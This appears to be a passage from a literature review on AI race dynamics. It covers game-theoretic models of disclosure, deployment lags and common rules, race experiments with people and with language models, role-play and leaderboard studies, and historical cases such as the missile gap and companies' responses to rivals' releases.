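In the model so far, the pacing firms observe each other's capability in real time. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a deployment lag, L, in which a firm's newest model earns profits and creates risk only after its release. By racing unseen for the length of the lag, a firm can build a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the rival never closes the gap.

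For example, suppose r = 0.10, α = 0.06, β = 0.03 and g = 0.5, with time in years. A year of full-speed development then raises a firm's own profits by about 6% and lowers its rival's by about 3%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The two cutoffs are hazards of 1.5% and 3% a year.

Pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.015), or 11.76 times a year's current profit. Cheating is worth

1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b), where a = 0.055 + λ and b = 0.07 + λ.

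The longest lag that sustains pacing is the one that makes these two values equal.

| Hazard above the safety threshold, per year | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
| --- | --- |
| Below 1.5% | No lag works |
| 1.6% | 0.8 years |
| 1.8% | 2.6 years |
| 2.0% | 4.6 years |
| 2.5% | 12.3 years |
| 3.0% or more | Any lag works |

Nobody has measured these inputs for AI companies, and the results are sensitive to them. At a hazard of 1.6% and a lag of one year, cheating is worth 11.80 and pacing 11.76, a difference of about 0.3%. If α and β were both twice as large, the lower cutoff would be 3%, and a hazard of 2% would no longer support pacing at any lag. A year of AI progress is probably worth much more than 6% of profits, which makes pacing harder to sustain than it is in the table.

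The pattern is more useful than the figures. Prompt disclosure determines whether firms race only when they have a moderate amount to fear from a disaster. Firms with more to fear can slow down even if disclosure is long delayed, and those with little to fear will race however much they can see of their rivals.

Safety progress also has a large effect on the longest workable lag, which goes from 0.8 years to 4.8 if g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the hazard stays at 1.6%. The model takes g as given and doesn't cover what would raise it. But if publishing safety methods speeds up everyone's safety work, it could encourage restraint as much as reporting capabilities sooner would.

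The lag model understates the harm of secrecy because it leaves out how developers use unreleased models inside the company. They already use them to speed up their own research, and any internal use can itself go wrong. Copying reduces the harm, because if Birch can learn from Alder's released models, a secret lead shrinks and cheating is worth less.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an embedded evaluator. Disclosure can make pacing possible but does not guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

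### A prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a contest for market leadership and calculates how long development takes. Three AI labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when the labs race, and 69 months when a common rule sets the same share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff.

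The difference comes from what each decision-maker counts. Gan asks how much hazard a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept the delay. For a lab choosing alone, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the rate at which a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3% a month. Almost all of it is the contest term. Under a common rule the answer is just r, or 0.25%, since some lab wins the prize at any speed. Racing labs therefore put half of their computing power into capability research, while the common rule allows 0.06%.

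Gan takes the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research, and picks the value of κ that makes them choose to. The 69-month figure is calculated from these assumptions and changes with them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule's research share rises to 0.72%, and Gan's formula for arrival dates gives about 48 months. The contest also explains less of the extra risk from racing. Its share falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over removing it before and after the other cause, which is that each lab ignores most of the hazard it creates.

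The labs in this model also don't observe each other. Each lab picks one research share at the start and keeps it, so the model shows how incentives play out over time but cannot represent a slowdown that other labs notice and match.

In the model, if every lab publishes all its capability findings at once, the labs work from the same frontier and arrive together. No lab can get ahead, so the contest ends. Each lab's research also changes the hazard and the arrival date in the same proportion for everyone, so each lab weighs danger against delay as the whole industry would and slows to the pace of the common rule.

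This result is striking because detailed know-how is what companies most want to keep from rivals. It depends on labs publishing all their research immediately. A delay gives the publishing lab a head start, and keeping some research private gives it a reason to speed up again. Gan also notes that foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would read the findings too. Labs would still compete under a rule that made them publish test scores but let them keep their methods secret, so the result doesn't support capability reports in themselves.

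Safety audits reduce risk less in the model. Gan applies it to the White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to audits of their safety controls but not to a limit on speed. If audits led every lab to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, each lab would still gain as much as before from arriving early. Because the technology would be safer, each would also raise its research share from 50% to 75% at the expense of its customers. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%.

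The audits therefore help, but they don't slow anyone down. This is partly because Gan built the model so that labs cannot observe each other, which means a rival's good audit cannot reassure them.

One lab's restraint also reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If a single lab adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

### Uncertainty about who would win

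The players can also be states. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when each of two states would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant domain. Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI if that state wins. They set the benefit of a safe win at 1 and measure the harm from losing control relative to it.

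They find that greater uncertainty about the technology, σ, makes a pause possible under a wider range of conditions. The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race.

| How costly loss of control must be | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For a state to pause if its rival pauses | 1.59 | 0.76 |
| For a state to pause even if its rival races | 8.86 | 2.16 |

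With the larger σ, a mutual pause is stable even if losing control is somewhat less bad than winning safely is good.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence and how. In their equations, though, one of the two states always wins, and σ only affects how much luck decides which one. It is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu's formula, so a σ of 0.1 is a decisiveness of 10 and a σ of 0.2 is one of 5. Their finding is therefore that a less decisive race leaves more room for a pause. That is plausible, but it concerns the technology, not what the rivals know about each other. The model is also one-shot, so neither state can see the other pause and then respond.

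In this model, if one state leads by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the leader is willing to pause however high or low the cost of losing control, provided its rival pauses too. The trailing state will pause only if that cost is at least 3.56, compared with 1.59 when the two are level. A mutual pause is easiest between equals here, because a clear gap gives the weaker side more reason to race while the other pauses. The authors suspect that states unsure of who is ahead would find a pause easier, which would be a reason not to reveal the gap, but they leave this for future work.

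### Conduct and position

A rival's position is how far it has got, and its conduct is what it is doing, such as whether it has stopped, how fast it is moving, or whether it ran the tests it promised. In one-shot models, disclosure can only reveal position, because rivals choose simultaneously and there is no conduct to see until the race is over. In *Racing to Ruin*, the signal reveals only one fact about conduct, that the rival has stopped. The pacing firms see a rival's position and infer its conduct from how that position changes.

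This difference explains much of the apparent conflict between the two kinds of model. If Birch learns once that Alder is eight weeks ahead, it knows how many weeks of testing it would have to skip to catch up, but not whether Alder is completing its own sixteen weeks of testing. Birch has a reason to complete its own sixteen weeks if it learns that Alder has done so.

| What Alder discloses | What Birch learns about position | What Birch learns about conduct |
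| --- | --- | --- |
| One test score for its best internal model | The size of Alder's lead | Nothing directly |
| The same score every month | The size of the lead | Roughly how fast Alder is moving |
| An assessor's word that it finished its sixteen weeks of tests | Little | That Alder kept this promise |
| An assessor's word that it stayed within an agreed limit on training compute | Only what the limit implies | That Alder kept to the limit |

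News about rivals' relative positions can affect their effort even when safety is not at stake. *Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) analyses a research contest between a leader that has made one of two necessary breakthroughs and a chaser that has made neither. The organiser can announce the chaser's first breakthrough or keep quiet until the end. Keeping quiet never makes the chaser give up earlier, while announcements can prolong the leader's effort when the deadline is late. Because announcements can affect the two sides differently, they are an imprecise way to slow a race.

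Position is also a poor guide to whether restraint is still safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers two countries that pause while their computing power keeps growing. The gap between their best models stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power, so it needs less time to catch up. In Gan's scenario, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the halted leader if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in.

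With less time to respond, the countries need closer monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In the example, which has a planned pause of 36 months, this happens after about 19 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement stays worthwhile until about month 32. By then, too little of the pause is left for a secret programme to catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Gan chose the payoffs and costs behind these dates for illustration. Regardless of those values, officials who tracked only the two countries' capability scores would see no change during the whole period, so they would have to watch data centres and training runs instead.

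A very brief report on a rival's conduct can be enough to sustain pacing. The strategy that sustains it in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends only on whether the rival has departed from the agreed path. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in the middle range of hazards, racing is the best reply to a departure whatever the firm believes about the size of the hidden lead. A prompt yes or no from a trusted assessor on whether the rival has departed would therefore support the same equilibrium as full access to the rival's test results. Birch would learn that Alder was still pacing without learning that it was eight weeks behind.

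Information about a company's conduct cannot always be separated from information about its position. An announced halt can reveal capability, just as new precautions can. Conduct is also harder to judge when one company starts ahead. Under the pacing equilibrium, Birch may race until it draws level and must then slow down, so nobody can tell whether its speed is a breach without knowing both companies' positions. The assessor would need to know those positions, but Alder and Birch would not.

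## Experiments and simulation games: how people and AI models behave in a race

Race models assume that rivals correctly work out their best choice. People misjudge odds and copy each other, so their response to news about a rival may differ from the models' predictions. Researchers have run a few experiments on how people behave in situations resembling an AI race, and many more on how feedback affects effort in ordinary contests.

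### Safe and unsafe moves

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chooses Safe, which moves them 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also pays more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round has a 20% chance of being the last. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

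Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who always played Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and one who played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Even the smallest lead wins the race, so a single Unsafe move is very tempting. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90% and a rival who always plays Safe, a player can expect about 59 units from always playing Safe, 99 from playing Unsafe once and 12 from always playing Unsafe.

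The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced. After seeing these results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, whose players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time.

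The findings about rivals and race position are exploratory because the researchers looked for them after the planned tests had failed. A new experiment is needed to confirm them. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The firmer of these findings is that players tend to answer a rival's Unsafe move with one of their own. In the fullest regression, the odds that a player who has just played Safe and has an average lead will play Unsafe next are about 1.8 times as high if the rival has just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A preregistered type of regression, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.28 (p = 0.057). Part of the pattern may therefore come from how a pair's whole race had gone rather than from a reply to the last move.

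The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), but this too applies only when both players have just played Safe. An interaction of +0.466 (p = 0.011) reverses the sign for players who have just played Unsafe. The table adds up the coefficients for each case.

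| Last round | Effect of one more step of lead on the odds of playing Unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| Both played Safe | Falls by 26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | Falls by 8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | Rises by 19% |
| Both played Unsafe | Rises by 23% |

Falling behind is therefore associated with more Unsafe play only among people who have just played Safe. In the regression without interactions, being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play (0.106, p < 0.1). This is hard to interpret because playing Unsafe puts a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were already inclined to play Unsafe.

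The rules also give trailing players a special reason to play Unsafe. Losers face no setback, so players who expect to lose expect no penalty for an Unsafe move. A trailing AI company, however, would not be spared in a disaster that hits everyone.

After every round, the screen showed each player the rival's move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Nobody played without this information, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it made the race more or less dangerous. The results do suggest that seeing a rival's move can encourage both caution and recklessness, since players were also more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had played Safe. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on this kind of response. Even with this response, players in the experiment chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall.

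### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models in August 2026. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from the human experiment.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
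| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% |

Each model's play also varied much less than people's. A clustering algorithm found eleven common patterns of play, and the human players used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and three cautious patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but about half of its races fitted none of the eleven patterns.

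The models also differed in what influenced their choices. For people, the rival's last move best predicted the next choice, with 48% of the predictive weight. It had a similar weight for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race. Claude Opus 5 mostly responded to the stated risk, playing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

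Instructions had a large effect. The researchers told some models their company executive's attitude to risk, using a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious level to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. A model can therefore make valid moves without understanding how the race works. The test does not show whether the seven models had the same trouble.

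These results are a poor guide to how executives would react to a competitor's report. They would matter more directly if companies let AI agents make competitive decisions, because two agents with the same information could behave in opposite ways. Researchers can also use language models to try out a new experiment cheaply before recruiting people. But they shouldn't use the models to estimate how disclosure affects people, because a single line of instructions could easily change a model's behavior more than disclosure does.

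The game's results also suggest that a sharp threshold in a race model, such as the exact lead at which a rival gives up, is likely to be much more blurred in practice. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model of a population in which players imitate whichever strategies earn most. Pham and colleagues calculate that, when imitation strongly follows earnings, players in this model would choose Unsafe 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk. People actually chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The version of the model that best fits people's behaviour has a lot of random behaviour and only a weak pull towards higher earnings.

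### Secrets in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to build AI that transforms society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each team commits to its actions for a turn before learning what the others have done, and can keep its research or policy actions secret.

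Players spied on each other in most games, and some signed treaties against advancing AI further while secretly continuing the research. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity then broke the agreement, although the facilitators made cheating harder when the teams had put effort into verification.

Even when all research was public, a race between the companies "almost always" followed. This differs from Gan's model, in which immediate publication ends the contest because everyone finishes at the same time. In the games, companies still competed to recruit researchers and to make the next advance first. Sometimes the side in second place learned from published research or spying that its rival was close to the final technology, and attacked to stop it. No team delayed deploying that technology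 over an imminent safety concern, though the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that governments are at a constant disadvantage because companies know more. Officials in the games were often still dealing with the effects of the last generation of AI while companies worked on the next. American companies also frequently hid what they were doing from their government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that governments need to anticipate new developments or control their pace, and that the deception strengthens the case for rigorous audits of AI labs. Such audits would be a form of restricted disclosure. Players rarely prioritized audits, so the games provide little evidence on whether they work.

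The evidence has other weaknesses. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many actions and wrote the paper. They built the game to have companies race ahead of passive governments, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Nobody assigned secrecy or openness at random, so games with public research may have differed in other ways. However, at least 39 games included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance, which gives the players' choices some realism that a short online experiment lacks.

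### Contests with and without a leaderboard

Experiments on ordinary contests do vary disclosure. Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, normally shows every team's score on a public leaderboard during the contest. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, used data from 57 of these contests to model when teams continue or give up, then calculated what would happen without the leaderboard. They found that showing it raised the number of entries by 21% on average and the best score by 1.7%, mainly because stronger teams submitted more. They also ran 44 student contests, showed the leaderboard in a random half, and again found significant increases in both entries and top scores.

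A leaderboard can also reduce effort. In a laboratory contest described in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022), players paid for random draws of an innovation's quality, and the best draw by a fixed deadline won. Some players saw only their own score, as in the private-information case, while others also saw the leading score. The researchers calculated that in a short enough contest the leaderboard would lower both the number of draws and the winning quality, because trailing players would see little hope of catching up. The results largely matched this prediction. Trailing players drew more than leaders, but both drew less as the leading score rose.

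How detailed feedback is may matter less than one would expect. In *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) had 180 students bid for a prize in two stages. Both bidders paid their bids, win or lose. Between the stages, students learned the rival's exact bid, who was ahead, or only whether the rival had bid at least a certain amount. Total bids averaged between 7.0% and 8.7% above the value of the prize in all four versions and did not differ significantly. Given the published error margins, a difference of more than about 8% of the prize is unlikely. The only rounds without feedback were for practice, so the experiment compares kinds of disclosure with each other and not with secrecy.

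The size of the gap did affect the students who were behind. Among students who saw exact bids, those trailing by half the value of the prize were about 30 percentage points more likely to bid nothing in the second stage than those who were level. *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests* (Klein and Schmutzler, 2021) also found that a single large prize discouraged players who were behind, but that they worked harder than the leaders in repeated contests with smaller prizes. It is less clear that trailing competitors take bigger risks. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments* did not find this effect among professional teams, although theory predicts it.

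These results support one claim of the race models, that people's response to a rival's position depends on whether they think they can catch up. A wide gap can make the player behind give up, much as distant rivals relax in the public-information case. But a leaderboard can raise or lower effort on average, so a government could not assume that publishing capability scores would speed companies up or slow them down.

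The 21% increase in entries is also not a direct measure of safety. Contestants can work harder without making anyone less safe, while AI companies may gain speed by skipping tests. A careless winner on Kaggle harms nobody, so contestants have no shared disaster to avoid and no reason to match a rival's restraint. Leaderboard experiments therefore omit the main reason observation helps in the models of races over time.

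One result from Kaggle bears on decisiveness. The leaderboard tended to increase entries more in contests where strong teams' scores varied a lot, which makes the lead change more often. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that openness is safer when luck plays a larger part. If AI companies behaved like Kaggle teams, openness under those conditions would also increase their effort, and the effect on safety would depend on where the extra effort came from.

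### An experiment that would test disclosure

No published AI race experiment appears to have varied what the players know about each other. Fernández Domingos and Han list transparency and monitoring among the extensions they would like to see. Their game could be adapted into a test with three changes to the rules.

First, each player would get a random head start of up to six steps. A player who always plays Unsafe gains only 4.5 steps on a Safe rival over nine rounds, so some gaps would be too wide to close. Second, a disaster would wipe out both players' earnings, and its probability would depend on how often the winner played Unsafe. Third, the loser of a safe race would receive part of the prize. Paying the loser half as much as the winner would set enmity at 0.5.

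The researchers would then assign pairs at random to one of seven versions.

| Version | What the players see | What it represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only their own position and moves | Private information |
| 2 | Also the rival's head start, once | A single capability report |
| 3 | Also the rival's moves, but not its head start | Reports on conduct |
| 4 | Both the head start and the moves | Full public disclosure |
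| 5 | The same as version 4, but three rounds late | A deployment lag |
| 6 | Only their own, while an official sees everything and can order two Safe rounds | A confidential report to a government |
| 7 | Only their own, while an official with the same power sees nothing | A government without reports |

Version 2 shows the head start only once because a running total would reveal every move. Version 7 is meant to separate the value of the official's information from the value of the power to give orders.

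If the one-shot models are right, version 2 should be more dangerous than version 1 for pairs who start close together and safer for pairs who start far apart. If the models of races over time are right, version 3 should be safer than version 1, and version 5 should lose some of the benefit of version 4.

The main measure should be the probability of disaster, which depends on the winner. The average rate of Unsafe play across all players would understate the danger, because Pham and colleagues found that human winners in the original experiment had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

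This would need many more people than the original experiment, which had between 49 and 70 pairs in each group. If disclosure had about as large an effect as changing the maximum risk from 10% to 60%, which was a third of a standard deviation, a standard calculation gives about 145 pairs per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly 2,300 people, including the officials. Paying each of them the original maximum of £7 would cost about £16,000. Comparing close pairs with distant ones would need an even larger sample.

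## What rivals did when they learned of each other's progress

No AI race experiment has varied what the players know about each other, but real rivals have differed widely in how much they knew. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four historical cases by whether the rivals knew each other's capability and by how far the weaker side was behind a capable leader, then judge how much risk the weaker side took.

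| | Small gap | Large gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability private | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Capability public | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

This pattern matches the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which predicts that openness is risky between close rivals and calming between distant ones. But it is weak evidence for the model, because there is only one case for each combination, they picked the cases to illustrate the model, and the four races differed in much more than information. The cases are more useful for checking whether people acted for the reasons described in the model. The missile race is well documented, and it fits the table only in part.

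### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev then boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

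US officials feared that if the Soviet Union had several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1961, while the United States still relied mainly on bombers, a surprise attack might leave the United States unable to hit back in strength. The journalist Fred Kaplan explains this fear in *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a JFK Library panel.

The secret US estimates started high and fell. In the table, the 1957 figures come from the Arms Control Association's article and the 1960 figures from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The last row comes from the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, a State Department edition of the original document.

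| Date of estimate | Date it refers to | CIA | Air Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 missiles | 500 missiles |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 missiles | 200 missiles |
| September 1961 | 1961 | 10–25 launchers (agencies' joint estimate) | About 50 launchers |

In reality, the Soviet Union had deployed two intercontinental missiles by the end of 1960 and had four in 1961. The United States never had fewer in service than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

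The estimates were so high partly because analysts projected how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, rather than how many it was likely to build. They were also repeating an earlier mistake. At an air show in 1955, the Soviets flew the same few bombers past foreign observers repeatedly, and US analysts came to expect 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. CIA economists then worked out that Soviet factories could not be producing nearly that many. Kaplan says that other analysts concluded the Soviets must have switched to missiles, and applied the figure of 500 to those instead.

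The Air Force also gained from high figures, because they justified more American missiles and bombers. As Day recounts in *Of myths and missiles*, its generals defended the figures by arguing that large numbers of missiles might be in the parts of the Soviet Union that U-2 spy planes had not photographed.

Spy satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, gradually ruled this out. Kaplan says that senior officials understood by about March 1961 that there was no gap, or that it favoured the United States. The agencies' joint estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet launchers in June, and fell to between 10 and 25 only in September. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. It did learn that it was ahead, but not by exactly how much. The historian John Prados, another member of the panel, points out that the number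 four never appeared in a US national estimate.

The American build-up continued anyway. By the autumn of 1961 the United States had already ordered 600 Minuteman missiles for protected underground launchers. In the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, most of the advisers thought that the planned forces exceeded what military needs alone could justify, and that the new intelligence strengthened the case for smaller forces. By 1967 the country had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967).

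Kennedy had asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, why they had to buy so many missiles. The historian Tim Naftali, also on the panel, says the answer was political, because nobody wanted to be responsible if the Soviets began a major programme and the United States was behind four years later. The advisers' memorandum adds that much of the public believed security required ever more missiles, and that the government would have to work hard to change this view.

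### Secrecy, bluff and late correction

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly disclosing its true capability. This claim is easier to assess by looking separately at Soviet and American secrecy, Khrushchev's boasts and the late correction.

Soviet secrecy made high estimates of the Soviet missile force hard to refute. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he could not explain why in public without revealing the U-2 flights, which the government also kept secret from most of Congress. Meanwhile, the Air Force leaked its own estimates to the press. Restricted information gave a few officials a more accurate view, but it did little to calm the public argument that was driving the build-up.

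Khrushchev's bluff made matters worse because it was hard for a president to ignore. Naftali asks how Eisenhower or Kennedy could have told voters that the Soviets were bluffing when neither had a firm count of Soviet missiles and the Soviets were putting pressure on Berlin. In late 1959 Khrushchev had decided to remain behind while he spent more on consumers, cut conventional forces and waited for better missiles. He bluffed because he feared that the United States would exploit his weakness if it knew. He could check whether the bluff was working because a Soviet spy in the Pentagon had access to the American estimates. Naftali judges that Khrushchev did not see that his bluff was encouraging the United States to widen its lead.

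Sputnik made the Soviet bluff about the number of rockets they had more believable. The satellite proved that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, but not how many they had. A true disclosure about one capability can therefore support a false claim about another. An AI company's impressive demonstration, for instance, gives rivals very little information about how cheaply or widely the company can run the model.

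The correction came too late to prevent the orders for missiles. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech making clear that the United States was ahead. He later told WGBH, a Boston public broadcaster, that the administration wanted to reassure its allies and show Khrushchev that it did not feel weak. Naftali says that Khrushchev, who now knew his bluff had failed, responded by putting pressure on the United States around the world in 1962, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis had other causes too, including the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. But if Naftali is even partly right, accurate public information about a large gap contributed to the crisis.

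Naftali also finds it odd that nobody in the administration seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, since the Kennedy brothers had a secret channel to him. A private message might have corrected the error without humiliating him, though it would not have reassured the allies.

This case does not fit the table neatly. The United States built so many missiles while it was ahead, wrongly believing it was behind. This still supports part of the model's argument, because fear of an unseen rival led to unnecessary racing. The Soviet Union, which was actually behind, knew roughly where it stood. It held back at first, as the model predicts for a state that knows it is far behind, but took much greater risks once the United States also knew who was ahead.

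A clear lead can also tempt the leader to strike first. The American Prospect (1994) describes a National Security Council meeting in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, at which Kennedy heard a briefing on a possible American nuclear first strike. He never ordered one. The race models leave out this danger because in them a leader with a comfortable margin becomes more careful.

The risk in the model also differs from the risk of buying too many missiles. In the model, a state makes a new technology less safe to get it sooner. A country that buys 1,000 missiles when it needs fewer may make the world more dangerous, but it has not necessarily skipped any safety work on them.

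### The other historical cases

Sputnik is the best example of a public demonstration speeding up a close rival. Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority and underestimated Soviet progress. He raised the programme's priority after the launch. An American attempt failed in December, but the United States put a satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. The public took the Soviet launch as proof that the country was behind, although American Heritage argues that the United States was winning both the arms race and the early space race.

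It is less clear that the haste reduced safety. Hurrying may have caused the December failure, but rockets often failed in those years. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that the space race probably carried less overall risk than many other technology races, and the accident they mention, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, happened in 1986. The case therefore shows that a public demonstration made a rival hurry, which is only half of the model's claim.

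Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as an example of secrecy keeping a race calm. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979, built five more and dismantled them all in 1990–91. The researchers argue that rivals did not respond with programmes of their own because they did not know how far South Africa had got. Their paper describes the bombs as thermonuclear, but South Africa built simpler fission weapons.

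South Africa's nuclear program is in the small-gap column, but the two superpowers were far ahead of it, and Emery-Xu and colleagues name no close competitor that would have raced if it had known about the program. The program was also not fully secret, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exports of nuclear fuel. Secrecy may well have spared South Africa a stronger reaction, but that doesn't show that secrecy calms a race between near equals.

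The Non-Proliferation Treaty is cited as a case where a large, well-known gap discouraged racing. Countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build a bomb but did not, while North Korea, which was much more hostile to its rivals, did. Knowledge of the gap probably contributed to this restraint. However, countries in the treaty also receive peaceful nuclear technology, accept inspections and risk severe retaliation if they cheat. Any of these could explain their restraint, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of information alone.

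Allied fear of a German atomic bomb is not in the table, but it resembles the missile gap. The United States did not know how far Germany had got, and feared the worst. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a letter to President Roosevelt, but the article they cite dates from 1947, two years after Roosevelt died. Einstein was speaking with hindsight, and he did not work on the bomb project.

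The effect on safety was mixed. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. His colleagues did them and found ignition improbable, though some worried until after the first test. The project also kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. As with the missiles, the programme already had its staff, money and supporters when good news about the rival arrived, and it did not slow down.

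### How AI companies respond to rivals' releases

A rival's new model is the closest equivalent of Sputnik for an AI company. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff to put other projects aside and focus on improving ChatGPT.

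These episodes show companies changing their plans after a rival's release, but they do not show how much safety work anyone gave up. Google could respond to ChatGPT quickly because it already had a suitable language model that it had not released widely. It changed its decision about when to publish. If a company brings a release forward by shortening its tests, the danger rises. If it finishes the user interface sooner, it mainly shortens the deployment lag, which gives rivals a more up-to-date picture of its progress. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the company's test schedule from before the rival's release and a record of the tests it completed.

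### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies have written into their safety policies how they would respond to rivals. These policies are better evidence than release dates because they directly link a company's safeguards to its rivals' behaviour.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A "Critical" model could open up new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

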